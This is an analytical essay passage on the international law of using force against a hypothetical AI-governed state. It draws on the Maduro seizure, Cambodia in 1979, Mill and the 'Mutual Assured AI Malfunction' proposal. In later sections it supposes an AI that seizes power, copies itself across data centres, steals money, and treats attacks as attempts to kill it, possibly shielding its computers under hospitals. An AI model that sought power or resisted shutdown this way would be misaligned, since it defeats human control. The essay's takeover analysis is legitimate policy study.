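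On 3 January 2026 American aircraft struck military sites around Caracas while special forces captured Maduro and his wife and flew them to New York for trial. Venezuelan officials first said that at least 80 people had died, and the interior minister later said at least 100. Cuba said that 32 of its citizens died in combat.

The American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, called this a "law enforcement operation" and said that Maduro "was not a head of state". But police may not make arrests in another country without its consent. When Israeli agents abducted the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the Security Council asked Israel to make reparation. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* adds that a serving head of state keeps his immunity even if other governments withdraw recognition. Otherwise, any government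 could make a foreign leader liable to arrest by announcing that he was not a head of state.

A claim of self-defence would be no stronger. The administration had already used that argument to justify attacks on boats it said were carrying drugs, claiming that drug cartels were carrying out an armed attack on the United States. Just Security replies that drugs pass through many sellers before reaching users, who buy them willingly.

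In a memo released on 13 January, the Justice Department's lawyers argued that the president had authority under American law to capture Maduro (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). They reached no definitive conclusion about how international law applied, according to KEYT.

### Could González have consented?

The best legal argument for the operation relies on recognition. Kontorovich (2026), in *Was Trump’s Maduro Operation Illegal?*, points out that the United States did not regard Maduro as president, so his objection was irrelevant to the United States. González, whom he describes as the recognised head of the government, had welcomed the "decisive hours" and reposted a statement that the hour of freedom had arrived. Kontorovich thinks this could count as consent. In his view, each state has to decide for itself who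 governs another, since no central authority does. He accepts that this invites abuse, citing Russia's seizure of Crimea, which Moscow claimed Ukraine's ousted president had requested.

The legal scholar Brad Roth had already rejected such an argument in *The Seizure of Maduro as a Repudiation of Legal Constraint* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). González had not set up a government in exile, and Maduro's government still held Venezuela's UN seat. Most states that called Maduro's re-election a fraud were expressing disapproval, and few denied that his government could legally act for Venezuela. Roth adds that even a real invitation from an elected government that never took office would not have been enough. He finds only four cases in which other states accepted force on behalf of such a government: Haiti in 1994, Sierra Leone in 1998, Côte d'Ivoire in 2011 and The Gambia in 2017. In each, either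 the Security Council had authorised the force or states had broadly agreed, after long consultation, on who the lawful government was.

The 1989 invasion of Panama supports Roth's argument. When American troops removed the dictator Manuel Noriega, the US government said that Panama's elected leaders had approved. It also had reasons for invading that it lacked in Venezuela, since Panama's assembly had declared a state of war and Noriega's forces had killed an American serviceman. The UN General Assembly still called the invasion a "flagrant violation of international law".

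The United States' next step also undermines Kontorovich's argument. If González was the lawful head of government, Washington could have recognised him as president once Maduro was gone. Instead, it recognised Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who had objected to the attack.

### Other governments' reactions

The Security Council met two days after the seizure. Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries’ Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro* quotes Colombia and Russia calling it aggression, while Argentina praised President Trump's "decision and determination". The most relevant statements here came from states that had themselves rejected Maduro. Denmark and Chile did not recognise him as president, but Denmark called the operation a dangerous precedent and Chile condemned it. Britain called his claim to power fraudulent and reaffirmed its commitment to the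 Charter, without directly criticising the United States.

For Denmark and Chile, then, refusing to recognise a ruler did not make it lawful to remove him. A state that wanted to reject an AI-controlled regime without encouraging an invasion could do the same, preferably stating both positions in one announcement.

### Who governed Venezuela afterwards

Rodríguez took office as acting president on the day of the attack and at first insisted that Maduro was still the only president. Trump said the United States would "run" the country. He and his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, warned her government that it would face more force if it did not do as Washington wished. Just Security describes this threat as a further breach of the rule against intervention.

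Most other governments dealt with Delcy Rodríguez. Brazil condemned the operation but quickly recognised her as interim president, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How the World has Reacted to Delcy Rodríguez’s Rule* (2026). The article attributes Brazil's and Colombia's attitudes partly to fear that disorder would drive more refugees across their borders. The United States normalised relations on 5 March. Six days later it told a New York court that it recognised her as the "sole Head of State, able to take action on behalf of Venezuela". The State Department's letter to the court, reproduced by Shanmugam (2026), omits González from its history of American recognition since 2019.

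Her new status had practical effects almost at once. On 13 March Shanmugam, a lawyer opposing Venezuela's state oil company in another case, told an appeals court that the opposition's assembly no longer represented the country. According to Caracas Chronicles' *The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?* (2026), she now had authority over Citgo, Venezuela's oil refiner in the United States, but still needed permission from the US Treasury to take it over. Washington lifted its sanctions on her on 1 April. PolitiFact's *Why the Trump administration wants to grant immunity to Venezuelan acting president* reported that in July the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit against her because she had immunity as a recognised head of state. The United States had denied that immunity to Maduro, whose deputy she had been.

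The political results are still uncertain. María Corina Machado, the main opposition leader, returned to Venezuela in October and thanked Trump for opening the way to democracy, according to la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026). Rodríguez has been negotiating with the opposition since August over a new electoral council and supreme court, and the State Department has said she should leave the presidency vacant in 2027, MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reported. But as of 4 December no election date had been set, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Ruling Party Vows to Accept Votes* (2026). So far force has changed Venezuela's president and some of its policies, but Maduro's movement still controls the state.

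In a nominal human government, an operation like this would probably achieve even less. If soldiers captured the president, the AI system could have another minister sign its decisions the same afternoon. Rodríguez may have cooperated partly because she feared Maduro's fate. The threat of prison in New York would not work on an AI system, though the threat of losing its data centres might.

### Cambodia: a murderous regime keeps its seat

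The Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia in April 1975. Under their leader, Pol Pot, execution, starvation, overwork and disease killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population. The regime also raided Vietnamese border villages, killing thousands of people. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978, captured Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979 and installed a government of Cambodians who had broken with Pol Pot.

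Vietnam said that it had defended its border and that Cambodians had overthrown Pol Pot themselves. It did not claim to be rescuing them. Few governments outside the Soviet bloc believed its account. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members supported a call for foreign forces to leave, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

In September 1979 the General Assembly voted 71 to 35, with 34 abstentions, to accept the Khmer Rouge delegation as Cambodia's representatives. Cold War loyalties explain much of the vote, since China, the United States and Cambodia's non-communist neighbours all opposed Soviet-backed Vietnam. But many governments also refused to let an invading army decide who spoke for a country, which had been one of the League's objections to Manchukuo. Few of them defended Pol Pot's record. From 1982 a coalition of the Khmer Rouge and two non-communist groups held the seat. Vietnamese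 troops stayed until 1989, and the factions signed a peace agreement only in 1991.

Similarly, if a neighbour invaded an AI-controlled country and installed human ministers, the UN might keep seating the AI-controlled regime's diplomats, because they would be people with valid credentials and the new ministers would depend on a foreign army. The AI system might keep running in a friendly state's data centres as a kind of government in exile, with a vote in the General Assembly.

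Vietnam's invasion stopped the killing, which otherwise had no prospect of ending soon. It is hard to argue that Cambodians would have been better off if Vietnam had obeyed the UN Charter. If an AI-controlled regime were murdering its population on that scale, the case for force would be the same as it was in 1979, and the fact that an AI was in control would not strengthen it.

### Would the regime's existence justify an attack?

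Suppose instead that the AI-controlled regime has killed nobody and attacked no one. Its existence would not be an armed attack, because a country's form of government is not an act against other countries. If drug shipments that contribute to deaths are not an armed attack, then fear of what an AI system might do later is not one either.

Those who wanted to attack would therefore have to show that the regime was about to strike. Growing capability has not met that standard in the past. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor that it feared would produce nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A new data centre or a large order of chips would be weaker evidence than the reactor, since both have ordinary uses. Fear of a rival's growing power, the motive for preventive war that Goldstein describes, therefore has no basis in the law of self-defence.

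A cyberattack may come without the warning that an army massing at a border gives. Some lawyers therefore argue, reasonably, that an attack is imminent when the target state is about to lose its last chance to prevent it. Even on this view, the state needs evidence that the regime has decided to attack. It might get that evidence from a human government by intercepting an order or recruiting an official, but an AI system might leave none.

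Actual attacks would be easier to judge. If the regime's software shut down a neighbour's power grid and people died, many governments would probably call that an armed attack, though stealing data would not be one. An accident caused by one of the regime's subordinate systems would be harder to classify.

The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace before anyone has attacked. This is the only clearly lawful way to remove a dangerous regime at that stage. But any permanent member can veto the authorisation, so if an AI system governed one of them, the Council could never authorise force against it.

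If an AI seized power and constitutional ministers escaped abroad, they might be able to consent to foreign intervention. Roth's four cases suggest that they would need the support of a regional organisation and most other states before their invitation carried much weight. After a lawful handover, nobody would have the standing to invite foreign forces. If a human government remained in name only, its president might secretly ask for rescue, but his office would keep denying it in his name, and a would-be invader could easily forge the request.

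If the attack were unlawful, the AI system could also lawfully direct the country's forces against the invaders and ask other states for help, because the right of self-defence belongs to the state, whoever governs it.

### What an attack could destroy

American soldiers had to find one man in one city. Because an AI system is software, an attack would have to destroy every working copy or cut each one off from power and from the people and machines that obey it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how an AI that escaped control might copy itself across scattered data centres and steal money to pay for them. If a ruling system had done this before an invasion, the invaders might capture the capital and still face the same opponent.

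Copies of the system abroad would be easier to deal with if the host government cooperated, because its police could switch them off without any use of force. If the host refused, a strike on its territory would be an attack on a second country, which may only have rented out computers. Several hosts would have to act at once, since any delay would let the system move.

If the data centres stood in cities, bombing them could kill the people the attack was supposed to free. The laws of war prohibit an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to its military advantage. Planners would have to count patients who died when hospital systems failed, as well as people killed by the bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an economy can become so dependent on AI that people would lose their livelihoods if it were switched off. An invader would therefore need replacement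 systems for payments, water and food distribution ready on the first day, along with people who still knew how to run them.

### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues make the best-known proposal for using force against AI. They argue that if one great power came close to building an AI far more capable than humans, its rivals would feel threatened either way. If that power kept control of the system, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and because each side could expect this, none would risk a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers. The threats would escalate in roughly this order:

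1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and premises.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on those sites.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They think such projects are hard to protect. A data centre above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build. They want governments to keep the standoff from turning into a war by telling one another in advance how they would escalate, building large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

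The proposal concerns rival AI projects and assumes that humans govern. It would work less well against an AI system that already governed. Sabotaging a training run can prevent a system from being created, but a ruling system would already exist and could restore itself from copies. Human leaders who lose a project can try again or give up, whereas the AI system might see an attack on its data centres as an attempt to kill it and then have little reason for restraint. The first two steps might still delay a stronger successor, which would slow the shift in power. But a regime that discovered the sabotage might expect an invasion to follow.

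The advice on where to build data centres is sound, but states would have to follow it before any takeover. A ruling system that expected an attack would have a strong reason to place its computers under apartment blocks and hospitals.

A parliament might also hesitate to give an AI system control of the army if neighbouring states had threatened to disable the system. But Article 2(4) prohibits threats of force as well as its use, so a public threat to bomb the data centres would itself be unlawful. Neighbours could lawfully threaten to stop selling chips, though Rhodesia's experience suggests that such pressure may take years to work.

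### Mill and the last chance

John Stuart Mill argued in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) that outsiders should generally not overthrow a country's own government for its people, even a tyrannical one. He thought that people who did not value liberty enough to fight for it would soon lose it if foreigners gave it to them, and that fighting for it would teach them to keep it. Cambodia gives his argument some support. Hun Sen, a minister in the government Vietnam installed, became prime minister in 1985 and held the office until 2023, sharing it for a few years.

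Mill's argument assumes that the people have a chance of winning. They might have no chance against an AI system that never aged and did not need human soldiers or officials, however much they valued liberty. If so, leaving them to free themselves would mean leaving them under its rule forever.

Mill made an exception that fits this case fairly well. He thought outsiders could help a nation against a foreign army, including one propping up its tyrant, because even a free people might be unable to defeat a much stronger foreign power. Losing to such an army would not show how much the people wanted liberty, and neither would losing to an AI with overwhelming force. In *On Liberty*, published the same year, he also argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up all future use of his freedom. Like the claim that self-determination is inalienable,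 this is a good reason not to treat an irreversible vote for AI rule as binding. It is a much weaker reason to invade, because an invasion kills people, unlike refusing to enforce a contract.

The last-chance argument relies on a forecast that the regime would be permanent, which no one could know. The regime might depend on foreign chips for decades, split into competing systems, or agree to hand back some of its powers, while an invasion would certainly kill people now. A government that wanted a neighbour's oil could make the same forecast in bad faith. Unless the regime was attacking other countries or killing its own people on a large scale, the chance that it would last forever would not justify a war.

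The argument is more persuasive while the takeover is incomplete and people are resisting it. Their resistance would meet Mill's test, and outsiders might only have to supply communications, refuge or weapons. But the rule against intervention, as Hasar describes it, also prohibits arming rebels against another state's government. For the help to be lawful, a government with a constitutional title would probably have to request it, ideally before the AI system drove it out of the capital. Countries that feared a takeover could agree in advance on who may make such a request and how others would verify it.
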